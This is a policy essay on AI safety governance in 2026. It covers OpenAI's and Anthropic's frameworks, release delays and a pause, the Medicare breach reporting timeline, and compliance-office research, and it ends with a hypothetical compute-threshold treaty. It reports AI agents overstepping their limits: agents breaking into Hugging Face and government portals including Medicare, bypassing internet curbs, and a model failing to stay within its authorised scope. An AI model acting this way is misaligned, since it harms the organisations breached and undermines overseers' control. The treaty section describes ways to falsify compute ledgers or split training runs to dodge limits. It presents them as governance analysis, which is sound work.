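Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals that it calls nonbinding. One was to build a system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Goals like this can get work done without the threat of a penalty, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and it did not have to hold back a product to reach it.

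### A disputed safeguard at OpenAI

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but as a precaution it applied safety training, automated monitoring and limits on access to the advanced capabilities.

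Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. The group said OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards that its own framework required for a high rating. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". AllMind's news digest *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law* adds that OpenAI considered the disputed safeguards unnecessary for this model.

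The dispute is therefore about the meaning of a rule that OpenAI wrote. The managerial theory recommends resolving ambiguity through patient discussion, but this works less well when the company that benefits from the ambiguity also wrote the rule. An exporter who is unsure how to classify a pressure gauge can ask the Commerce Department for a ruling, but OpenAI's staff wrote the framework, interpreted it and decided that the release complied. It is unclear who approved the interpretation, or whether anyone on the legal or safety teams disagreed.

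The Midas Project, which made the accusation, had its own dispute with OpenAI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had subpoenaed the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said a similar subpoena to another group was part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk. The Midas Project's motives matter little here, because anyone can compare the published framework with what OpenAI said it did.

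Only the state attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, and the public record appears to contain only the allegation and the denial. When OpenAI released the model, it offered developers $10 million in free use of its systems for work on cyber defence. The law's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which would not have delayed the release. A court ruling on how to read safety frameworks might have made OpenAI more cautious about the next one.

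By August OpenAI wanted California to strengthen its AI law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had opposed an earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had strong reasons to change its position. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A stricter law would also apply to competitors, so OpenAI would avoid the disadvantage that led Anthropic to drop its pledge.

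### Four weeks of delay for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, was the first serious test of "critical", the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model is critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The April 2025 version of the framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release.

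On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares models for release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the slowdown was possibly the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra.

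It did so on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

Suppose a new flagship model adds $10 billion a year to a developer's sales. Delaying it by 27 days postpones about $740 million of revenue, and the company loses only the customers who go to a competitor in the meantime. Cancelling it would cost the full $10 billion a year. OpenAI's safety staff therefore did not need much influence to win a 27-day delay, especially a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

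The delay did change how OpenAI works. OpenAI says it isolated its development systems more strictly, extended monitoring to everything the model did, and introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation. This evaluation checks whether a model behaves as intended, and staff cannot use the model internally until it passes. It is OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Leybold's sixth form, without which dispatch clerks could not let a shipment leave. Its value depends on who can waive it when a model fails, and whether that person is also responsible for the release date.

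A longer interruption came in late September, when OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the pause to incidents over the summer, while *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked it to an incident during a training run on 20 September. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to something that had already gone wrong.

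The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that internal testing can stop a product. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. The company's own evaluators raised the warning before customers had used the model. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny for its agents' behaviour, and releasing a model with the same fault would have been hard to defend.

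OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Outsiders cannot tell whether it pressed Altman to delay these models or he was already willing to, so they cannot tell what would have happened if he and the group had disagreed.

### The email to Medicare

The incident that embarrassed OpenAI most in Australia tested a different duty, telling others about a failure. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

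Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released them on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

| Date (Australia) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
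| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff start to confirm the weakness, and the head of information security alerts other executives | 87 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard | 92 |

OpenAI failed to detect the incident for the first 54 days. It found the incident only when it searched back through billions of agent runs, in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the security team already knew. The Australian government lost the last nine days. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours.

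Jason Kwon flew to Sydney to explain the delay to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Both reasons are plausible for a security team, which normally checks a fault before reporting it. A lawyer or government-relations officer would more likely have asked who in Canberra needed to know, but neither reason suggests that one was involved.

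OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep quiet. It had released Astra a week before it sent the email, and news that another OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal would have been unwelcome during the launch. No published email shows that the launch affected the timing, and the security team may have been slow. But if a compliance office had been required to report within a fixed period, OpenAI would have avoided the suspicion that it delayed the email for commercial reasons.

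The 15-day reporting deadline in California's SB 53 would not have solved the problem. Counted from 12 August, it would have fallen on 27 August, but the breach may not have met the law's definition of a critical incident, and any report would have gone to a California emergency office. A chemical plant's reporting officer knows which national authority to write to, but OpenAI's staff had no comparable office to contact. The UN's list of national contact points under Resolution 1540 was set up to fix this kind of problem.

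The hearing established facts that OpenAI had little reason to volunteer. Its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it, so Australia depended on the company's honesty. He apologised and said OpenAI would now notify those affected at once, even with incomplete information. It had recently told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours.

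He also said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting because it had been inventing its own standard. Altman declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The Australian government ordered reviews, and the affair strengthened its case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

OpenAI said publicly in late September or early October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search for other incidents. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases. That is reassuring, but Anthropic did the search itself, and Australian officials have no independent way to check it.

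### Employees who leave

Staff who lose an argument inside a company can still resign and say why. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left with a warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Leaving therefore probably cost him money, which makes his warning more credible. Other people who had recently left AI companies appeared at a New York City Council hearing on AI risks on 5 October, according to the Texas broadcaster KSAT.

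Anthropic's policy makes this kind of protest easier. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a former employer, in a way that would stop them from raising safety concerns.

Resignations attract attention, but an employee who resigns can no longer see the test results or refuse to sign anything. If the most worried people leave first, the next decision meets less resistance. Threatening to resign is more powerful than resigning, especially when many people make the threat together. The clearest example predates 2026 and worked against oversight. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and he was back within days. Many of them held shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. Staff who own part of a company have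 a financial reason to oppose a long pause, even if they agree with the safety team about the danger.

### Who could have stopped a release?

The optimistic reading of these episodes is that safety staff can stop a valuable product. OpenAI's evaluators raised the alarm about Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and their tests helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, before the attack, though it released Fable 5 to everyone else.

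The sceptical interpretation is that safety staff win only after a public incident, or when the delay is short. The order of events supports the point about incidents. In February, before any of the incidents, OpenAI released its first "high" model despite the dispute over its safeguards, and Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. OpenAI's pauses all came after July. But models also became much more capable between February and August, so the frameworks' stricter rules began to apply at about the same time as the incidents. There are too few cases to separate the two causes.

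The part about short delays fits Astra but doesn't explain what came later. OpenAI tied the end of its September pause to a condition rather than a date. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had filed to sell shares to the public five weeks earlier, so investors would have been watching its sales closely. The wording of the pause does not rule out sales to selected partners or internal use, so it may cost Anthropic less than it seems to.

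Amodei announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed principles for legislation. He wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed its own requirement to do so. Its policy still provides for delay when the company has a significant lead, but otherwise its executives can decide when to end the pause.

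No named compliance or safety officer at either company is publicly known to have refused consent to a release in 2026. The evaluators supplied the evidence, and executives who were already worried about another incident acted on it. It would be a harder test if an officer refused to approve a profitable model when there had been no recent incident, a competitor was selling something similar, and the chief executive wanted to go ahead.

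## What studies of compliance departments find

Researchers can seldom observe a compliance officer refusing a profitable sale or release, so they rely on court opinions, surveys, interviews and enforcement records. Most of this evidence comes from fields such as discrimination, privacy, pollution, bribery and banking. None of the studies below concerns a treaty, but all are relevant to whether a company with a compliance office behaves differently from one without.

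### Policies that courts accept as proof

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination at work but doesn't specify much about what employers must do to prevent it. Employers created anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations that they could point to. The managers who ran them often treated a complaint as a personality clash instead of a legal claim. Judges saw the same procedures in case after case and began to treat them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this process, in which the organisations a law regulates come to shape its meaning, "legal endogeneity".

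In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They separated opinions that merely mentioned a company's procedures from those in which the judge inferred fair treatment from the procedures without asking whether they worked. Opinions that made this inference became more common over time, and were most likely when the plaintiff had little clout or when the judge had to rule on something nobody can observe directly, such as a manager's motive.

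This is good evidence about judges but weak evidence about workplaces, because deference would do no harm if the procedures worked. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, accepts that such practices do little to change discrimination, but does not settle when a symbolic structure might be effective. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers do not always cause harm when they translate law into their own terms.

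Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly had already measured some of this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), using a survey of 708 private workplaces and the workforce figures those employers had filed with the government between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and diversity scores in managers' evaluations did least to raise the share of women and black men in management. Making somebody responsible for the result, through a plan, a committee or a full-time post, did most. A full-time post raised the odds of a woman or black man being a manager by somewhat more than 10 percent, and training worked better in workplaces where someone had that responsibility. Edelman's criticism therefore applies better to written policies than to staff responsible for results.

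Edelman thought companies adopted compliance structures mostly out of habit and sincere belief, but Kimberly Krawiec, an American law professor, suspected calculation. In many fields, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show an "effective" compliance structure. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argued that courts and agencies cannot tell effective structures from useless ones. If a serious programme costs $5 million a year, a manual with a telephone hotline costs $500,000, and both earn the same reduction in the fine, a company that cares only about money will buy the manual. Krawiec also reviewed the research available at the time and found little evidence that internal programmes reduce misconduct.

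American criminal courts have given credit for compliance programmes less often than her argument implies. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received credit for an effective programme. Nearly 90 percent had no programme. But large companies with programmes often settle with prosecutors and are never sentenced, and credit given in settlements is much harder to trace.

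A newer study by Huang, summarised by Simpson and van Rooij (2026) in *The Criminology of Regulation*, covers sentencing data from 2011 to 2023. Firms with compliance programmes had fewer convictions and shorter probation. They paid higher fines than firms without programmes under Obama, about the same under Trump and lower fines under Biden. Huang calls adopting a programme for such benefits "defensive compliance", by analogy with doctors who order tests to avoid lawsuits. The study measures how a programme affects a company's legal outcome after it is caught, so it cannot settle whether Krawiec was right about how programmes affect conduct.

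AI safety frameworks are susceptible to the process Edelman described, because developers interpret their own frameworks and there is no agreed measure of how well they manage catastrophic risk. If a California court ever has to decide whether a developer followed its framework, the judge will have little evidence beyond policies, sign-off forms and meeting notes.

### Privacy officers and Australian compliance staff

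The favourable evidence comes largely from interviews. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. American privacy law was patchy and weak on paper, yet these officers described their job as meeting customers' expectations, which went well beyond the statutes. They attributed this broader role to the Federal Trade Commission, which could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without defining them in advance, and to state laws that forced companies to announce data breaches. Since nobody could look up what the Commission would consider unfair, executives relied on the privacy officer to predict it.

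Mulligan and Bamberger later extended the work to almost 100 interviews in five countries. *The Modern Privacy Function* reports that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, whose legal systems differ greatly. The library summary of their *Privacy on the Ground* links this to ambiguity in the rules. Companies in those two countries had looser rules and stronger privacy management, while companies in more rule-bound France and Spain tended to treat privacy as paperwork.

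German officers also had legal protection. German law required most sizeable companies to appoint a data protection officer and made these officers hard to dismiss. Since 2018, the EU's data protection regulation has forbidden companies to instruct or penalise them over their work and has required that they report to the highest level of management. These rules protect the officers' jobs more than the "empowered official" rule in American arms-export law does, but they don't give the officers more power, because data protection officers can advise and complain but cannot block a product.

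A weakness of the interviews is that people admired by their peers were describing their own success. Ari Waldman's *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) draws on interviews with engineers and others who build products, and it reports that privacy officers' ambitions seldom reached them. Both accounts can be true of the same company, since an officer may influence the chief executive without affecting programmers' daily work.

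Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, studied how compliance staff gain influence. In *The Emergence of the Australian Compliance Industry* (1999), she argued that the success of compliance systems would depend largely on the skills and accomplishments of the new profession. Her book *The Open Corporation* (2002) describes a sequence in which senior managers commit themselves, often after a scandal, then hire specialists, and finally build the specialists' work into ordinary routines. A company can get stuck at any of these stages. Leybold went through all three, as its managers committed themselves after bad publicity, set up Herkert's office, and had dispatch clerks check a form.

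Parker and Nielsen's *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* (2006) reports a survey of 999 of the largest Australian businesses about their programmes for obeying competition and consumer law. Implementation was partial and often half-hearted, but better in firms that had faced enforcement action, even quite light action. The companies were describing themselves, so actual implementation was probably worse.

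Australian regulators often settle cases by making a company pay for an audit of its compliance programme. Parker (2003), in *Regulator-required Corporate Compliance Program Audits*, concluded that these audits were useful mainly as management reviews that prompt improvement, and less useful as assurance that the programme worked. A regulator who cannot see inside an AI developer would most want that assurance from the audits Illinois will require.

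### Counting violations

Two reviews summarise research comparing companies with and without compliance programmes. *Compliance Management Systems* (2021), by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, found that firms with certain kinds of system had fewer violations and managed risk better, but called the effects "rather modest". *Preventing Corporate Crime from Within* (2020), by Benjamin van Rooij and Adam Fine, covers compliance management, whistleblower protection and internal monitoring, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It found that these measures are more likely to work in the companies that need them least, where leaders are already committed, outside oversight is effective and the culture favours compliance.

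Neither review settles how large the effect is, partly because a good compliance office both prevents violations and detects a larger share of those that still occur. Suppose a company without a programme commits 100 violations and 10 percent are detected, so 10 are recorded. A similar company with a good programme commits 60 and detects 40 percent of them, so 24 are recorded. A researcher who compares the records would conclude that the programme more than doubled misconduct, although it prevented 40 violations.

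A small improvement in detection can hide a modest reduction in violations. If a programme prevents a fifth of violations, the number of recorded violations still rises if the detection rate improves by more than a quarter.

Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin point out in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* that the US government publishes detailed statistics on street crime but does not try to measure corporate crime, so they had to use proxies such as banks' reports of suspicious activity and complaints from consumers and whistleblowers. Garrett and Mitchell (2021), in *Testing Compliance*, describe a trap in which firms avoid testing their compliance programmes because a bad result, though useful to managers, could also help prosecutors. They call the outcome "hope-based compliance".

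Researchers can get around this problem by counting something a company cannot easily hide. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records from a large American supplier of whistleblowing hotlines and compared the number of internal reports with later lawsuits. Companies with one standard deviation more reports had about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20 percent less in settlements over three years. This suggests that a busy hotline is a good sign, but it does not show that hotlines prevent lawsuits, since employees may report more in companies that already treat them well.

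### Rank, reporting lines and pay

For AI developers, the most important question is whether an independent officer achieves more than a dependent one. Liu, Xu and Liu (2021), in *To control or to compromise?*, made one of the few direct tests. They found that companies with higher-ranked chief compliance officers were more likely to violate the American law against bribing foreign officials. Auditors also charged these companies more, even when no violation had occurred. The researchers concluded that promotion compromises the officer and allows a more aggressive policy.

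The result has other explanations. A company that sells to governments in corrupt countries has more opportunities for bribery and more reason to appoint a senior officer. Companies also promote compliance officers after getting into trouble, and a senior officer may uncover bribes that a junior one would miss. The study is a good reason not to treat a title as proof of independence, but weak evidence that a senior officer makes a company worse.

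Research on banks, by contrast, links stronger risk departments to better results. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored American banks on the strength of their risk departments, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and lower exposure to extreme losses during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

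These studies avoid the detection problem because bad loans surface whether or not anyone looks for them. But they cover risk officers, who warn about losses to the bank itself. Shareholders have good reason to want those warnings heard, whereas a compliance officer may have to stop something that would make money. A cautious board may also both pay its risk officer well and lend carefully, in which case the pay explains little about how the loans turn out.

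No study from 2023 or later appears to have tested compliance officers' independence, reporting lines or pay against later violations. Recent surveys do describe reporting lines. Corporate Compliance Insights reports a recruiting firm's 2024 figures, in which 53 percent of compliance chiefs at public companies were under the general counsel, 30 percent under the chief executive and 1 percent under the board. Nvidia's new compliance chief will report to both the chief executive and the board, which would be unusual. Leonid's *Compliance reporting lines are changing. But does it really matter?* cites Compliance Week's 2025 survey, which put 39 percent under the legal department and 29 percent under the chief executive, the latter down from 43 percent the year before. Much of that drop probably reflects differences in who answered the survey, since companies don't reorganise that fast.

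Compliance officers have preferences about whom they report to. One who worked under the legal department told Corporate Compliance Insights that in a dispute "Legal wins by default", while those who reported to the chief executive or the board were the most satisfied. This is evidence of how independent officers feel they are, but it would be more useful to know how often they had refused something.

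### Liability and retaliation

An officer deciding whether to object has to consider what could happen to her if she does or if she stays quiet. American securities regulators normally charge a compliance chief when she took part in the misconduct, misled regulators, or failed entirely in her duties, according to the law firm Proskauer's *SEC Cites Falsified Compliance Records in Two Recent SEC Settlements with CCOs* (2025). Peirce (2020), then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced these three categories to a 2015 speech. Both settlements in Proskauer's title, from July 2025, concerned officers accused of misleading examiners. These rules give an officer a strong reason not to doctor records the way BNP's staff did with payment messages, but a weaker reason to challenge a sale.

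Compliance officers sometimes carry more of the blame than their superiors. In a 2015 case described in Bloomberg Law's *The Controversy Over Compliance Officer Liability*, a judge held a brokerage's compliance chief liable for causing a business unit's violations, but cleared the chief executive because he had not known enough about them. The New York City Bar Association (2023) argues that the risk of liability can discourage officers from doing their jobs, cut them off from the rest of the business, or drive them out of the profession. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measurement of these effects.

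The effect of liability probably depends on whether the officer has stop authority. Thomas Haider ran compliance at MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, and could close outlets that customers' complaints linked to fraud. The US Treasury pursued him personally for leaving them open, and in 2017 he agreed to pay $250,000 and stay out of compliance work in the industry for three years. His case would have given officers with that power a good reason to use it, but an officer at BNP, who could only write memos, would have had a reason to write more memos or resign. German law avoided this problem at Leybold by making the chief executive liable.

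Retaliation can cancel out any incentive to speak up that liability gives compliance officers. *Chief Compliance Officers in the Hot Seat* (Causey, Pinder and Doersam, 2017) describes how Natasha Taft, compliance chief at the New York branch of the Agricultural Bank of China, filed a whistleblower complaint after the bank refused to correct breaches of anti-money-laundering law that she had found. In 2016, after she had left, New York's financial regulator fined the bank $215 million and criticised the branch for curbing its compliance chief's independence.

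*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said they were fired, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The figure covers employees of all kinds in the most serious cases, so it does not show what will happen to a compliance officer who puts an ordinary order on hold, though she will probably know some of the stories.

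### Where the studies agree and conflict

Almost every account of a programme that worked, including both reviews and Parker's book, mentions committed leaders. But if a programme works only under executives who already want it to, this finding is of little help to an outsider designing rules for reluctant companies.

The evidence on outside oversight is more useful because governments can supply that oversight. In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants that promised to police themselves were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely to keep it when they had poor records. *Out of Site Out of Mind* similarly found that violations fell by roughly a fifth while a government-appointed monitor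 was in the company, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left.

According to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, US federal banking regulators took 23 percent fewer formal enforcement actions in 2023–2025 than in 2017–2019, and the Federal Reserve's actions fell by nearly half. Oliver Wyman's *5 steps to a next-generation bank chief compliance officer* describes rapidly shrinking compliance budgets and headcounts at banks. Both organisations have an interest in the subject, but compliance cuts alongside weaker enforcement fit Veronica Root Martinez's argument in *Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026) that companies build programmes where enforcement has been heavy, not where their own risks are greatest.

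The studies reach different conclusions about vague rules. In Edelman's cases, vagueness let employers decide what counted as compliance, while in Bamberger and Mulligan's it made privacy officers indispensable. The difference may be who had the final say on what the rule meant. American employers faced judges who accepted their procedures, while the privacy officers faced a regulator that could look beyond a company's policy to what it had done with people's data. If that is right, a vague limit on AI training would strengthen compliance staff only if an outside body with access to the facts had the final say on its meaning.

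The studies also conflict over punishment. Parker and Nielsen doubted that bigger penalties were the right answer, although the deterrence formula implies that larger fines should produce more compliance. Their paper, *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, tested how fear of sanctions affected Australian firms' compliance systems just before the country raised its penalties for cartels. Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their promises when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This may be partly because firms that promise under threat have the most to hide. Companies may also listen less to an officer hired to satisfy a prosecutor once the prosecutor has gone.

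## A limit on AI training followed through a company

In this hypothetical example, a group of states, including the United States and China, agrees that a company must notify its government 30 days before starting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and must halt any such run if the government orders it to. An operation is a single calculation by a chip, such as one multiplication.

Governments already use counts like this to decide which models to examine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, but can estimate the size of a run beforehand. Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expected governments to raise it over time. The largest runs of 2026 probably exceed it, so a real treaty might choose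 a higher number, but the work inside the company would be the same.

### From the treaty to the halt order

Each state would first have to pass a statute. Suppose it creates a national authority to receive notices and order halts, and requires every developer to keep a ledger of its computation and appoint a treaty officer. Belfield expects domestic rules to grow in stages, from notice to a compulsory risk assessment and perhaps to advance approval of each training run. The authority would need forms and staff before the first deadline. American chemical plants waited more than two years for these to be in place.

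The company's general counsel reads the statute, appoints the treaty officer and settles her reporting line. The research director then proposes a run on 50,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform 2×10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the company expects to use only 40 percent of that speed. The treaty officer does the sum:

50,000 × 2×10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4×10¹⁹ operations a second

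10²⁶ ÷ 4×10¹⁹ = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The run will cross the limit about halfway through and end at roughly 2×10²⁶ operations, so the company has to give notice, which the treaty officer signs. If the statute also requires the chief executive's signature and makes him personally liable for signing a false statement, as German law did for Leybold's chairman, he has a reason to read the notice.

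A compute accountant, an engineer on the data centre team, keeps the ledger. For each job she records the number of chips, the hours, the utilisation and the purpose. She needs precise rules because many chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reported that no standard method of measurement existed, and treated the details as unimportant because the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for picking out the biggest models, but the details would matter under a legal limit, because companies would plan runs to end just below it.

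The ledger can still tolerate much larger errors than a plutonium account can. If the accountant's utilisation figure is off by up to a tenth in either direction, the run crosses the limit between day 26 and day 32, and the treaty officer can allow for that by giving notice early.

Runs planned to stay below the limit are harder to handle. Suppose the research director starts a 25-day run, which needs no notice because it will use only 8.6×10²⁵ operations. On day 24 the model is still improving and he wants two more weeks. He would have to pause the run on day 28 until the notice period ended. The treaty officer can avoid a dispute over this by requiring notice for any run that might be extended, and by setting an alarm at 8×10²⁵ operations, which this run reaches on day 23.

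Her signature is most useful if the company builds it into the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. If the scheduler will not start a large job without her code, the engineers on duty do not have to judge whether the job is lawful. Leybold's dispatch clerks checked for a signature in the same way.

Suppose the authority orders the company to halt the 60-day run on day 35. The order should go to someone who controls the chips, as the Commerce Department's letter lifting the Fable 5 controls did. Here, the cluster manager on duty receives it and stops the job. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if the last copy is three hours old, the company loses at most 0.4 percent of the work needed to reach the limit. If a chip costs $2 an hour, 50,000 idle chips cost $2.4 million a day, though the company can use them for other work. The research director will care much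 more about the delay to the product, so the statute should protect a cluster manager who obeys before anyone senior has agreed.

The halt order must also cover saved copies of the model, because a subsidiary abroad could load one and continue training. A security engineer who monitors large file transfers would be most likely to notice a copy being transferred.

The last document is the incident report. Suppose that, on day 24 of the 25-day run, the treaty officer learns that the researchers started from an older model and that the accountant left out the 2×10²⁵ operations used to train it. The true total is now about 1.03×10²⁶, and the company crossed the limit the day before without giving notice. The treaty officer has to tell the authority at once, even though she does not yet know why the entry was missing. OpenAI's security team waited 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach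 to write to the Australian government.

Whether she has anything to report depends on the treaty's wording. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could train a model just below a threshold, add untrained parts to it and train only those. If the rule counted each stage separately, a company could use 9×10²⁵ operations in each of two stages without giving notice. The method is attractive even without a treaty, because models grown this way can match ordinary ones with about half the computation. The treaty would have to count all the computation that went into a model, including the training of its predecessors.

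### False entries in the ledger

The accountant could also falsify the ledger, or colleagues could give her false information. The table applies three methods to the 50,000-chip run, which actually crosses the limit after 29 days.

| What the ledger shows | Operations recorded by day 29 | When the ledger reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 10²⁶ | Day 29 |
| Utilisation of 20 percent instead of 40 | 5×10²⁵ | Day 58 |
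| 80 percent of the work as answering customers' requests | 2×10²⁵ for training | Day 145 |
| Two unrelated runs, one after the other | 5×10²⁵ for each | Never |

Engineers would probably notice the false utilisation figure, since they watch utilisation to avoid wasting expensive chips. The facilities manager could also check the figure against the electricity records, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones.

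*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the 80 percent claim as an example of what a developer with its own data centre might try. The staff who run the service for customers know roughly how many requests arrive, and could see that those requests do not need 40,000 chips. The cluster uses about 35 million chip-hours in 29 days, worth $70 million at $2 each, and the finance department could see that customers had paid far too little to account for four-fifths of that.

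One training run falsely recorded as several unrelated runs is harder to spot, because each entry is accurate on its own. The researcher who loads the results of one run into the next would know that they are connected. The same paper proposes that the cluster log a digital fingerprint of all data that enters it, so that results carried over from an earlier run leave a trace.

A developer could also divide a training run among cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares this to "structuring", in which money launderers break a payment into smaller ones. A single cloud company can fairly easily detect a run split across its own data centres, but several companies would have to share customer information to detect one split between them, which raises antitrust and confidentiality problems. If governments set the reporting threshold well, a customer might need more than ten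 providers to escape it. The procurement manager who signed the developer's contracts would know about all of them.

Small sites are the hardest to watch. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) models a wealthy developer that keeps every cluster below the size it must report and links them over home-grade internet connections. One scenario allows only 16 high-end chips at each site and up to two years of training. If those chips matched the ones in the example, about 124 sites, with roughly 2,000 chips in total, could perform 10²⁶ operations in two years, before allowing for the slow connections. Training in secret would take longer, and few companies in a race could spare the time, but developers' unwillingness to wait two years is a weak safeguard for a treaty meant to last decades.

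In most of these cases an employee has a figure that contradicts the ledger, but nobody has the job of comparing them.

### Strengthening the treaty officer

Internal auditors could make that comparison. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using them to meet Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice. It distinguishes audits of the models, of the surrounding systems, such as logs and access controls, and of governance, including who can override a decision. Audits of models need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. The ledger falls under audits of the surrounding systems, which need only ordinary IT audit skills, so checking it should be relatively cheap.

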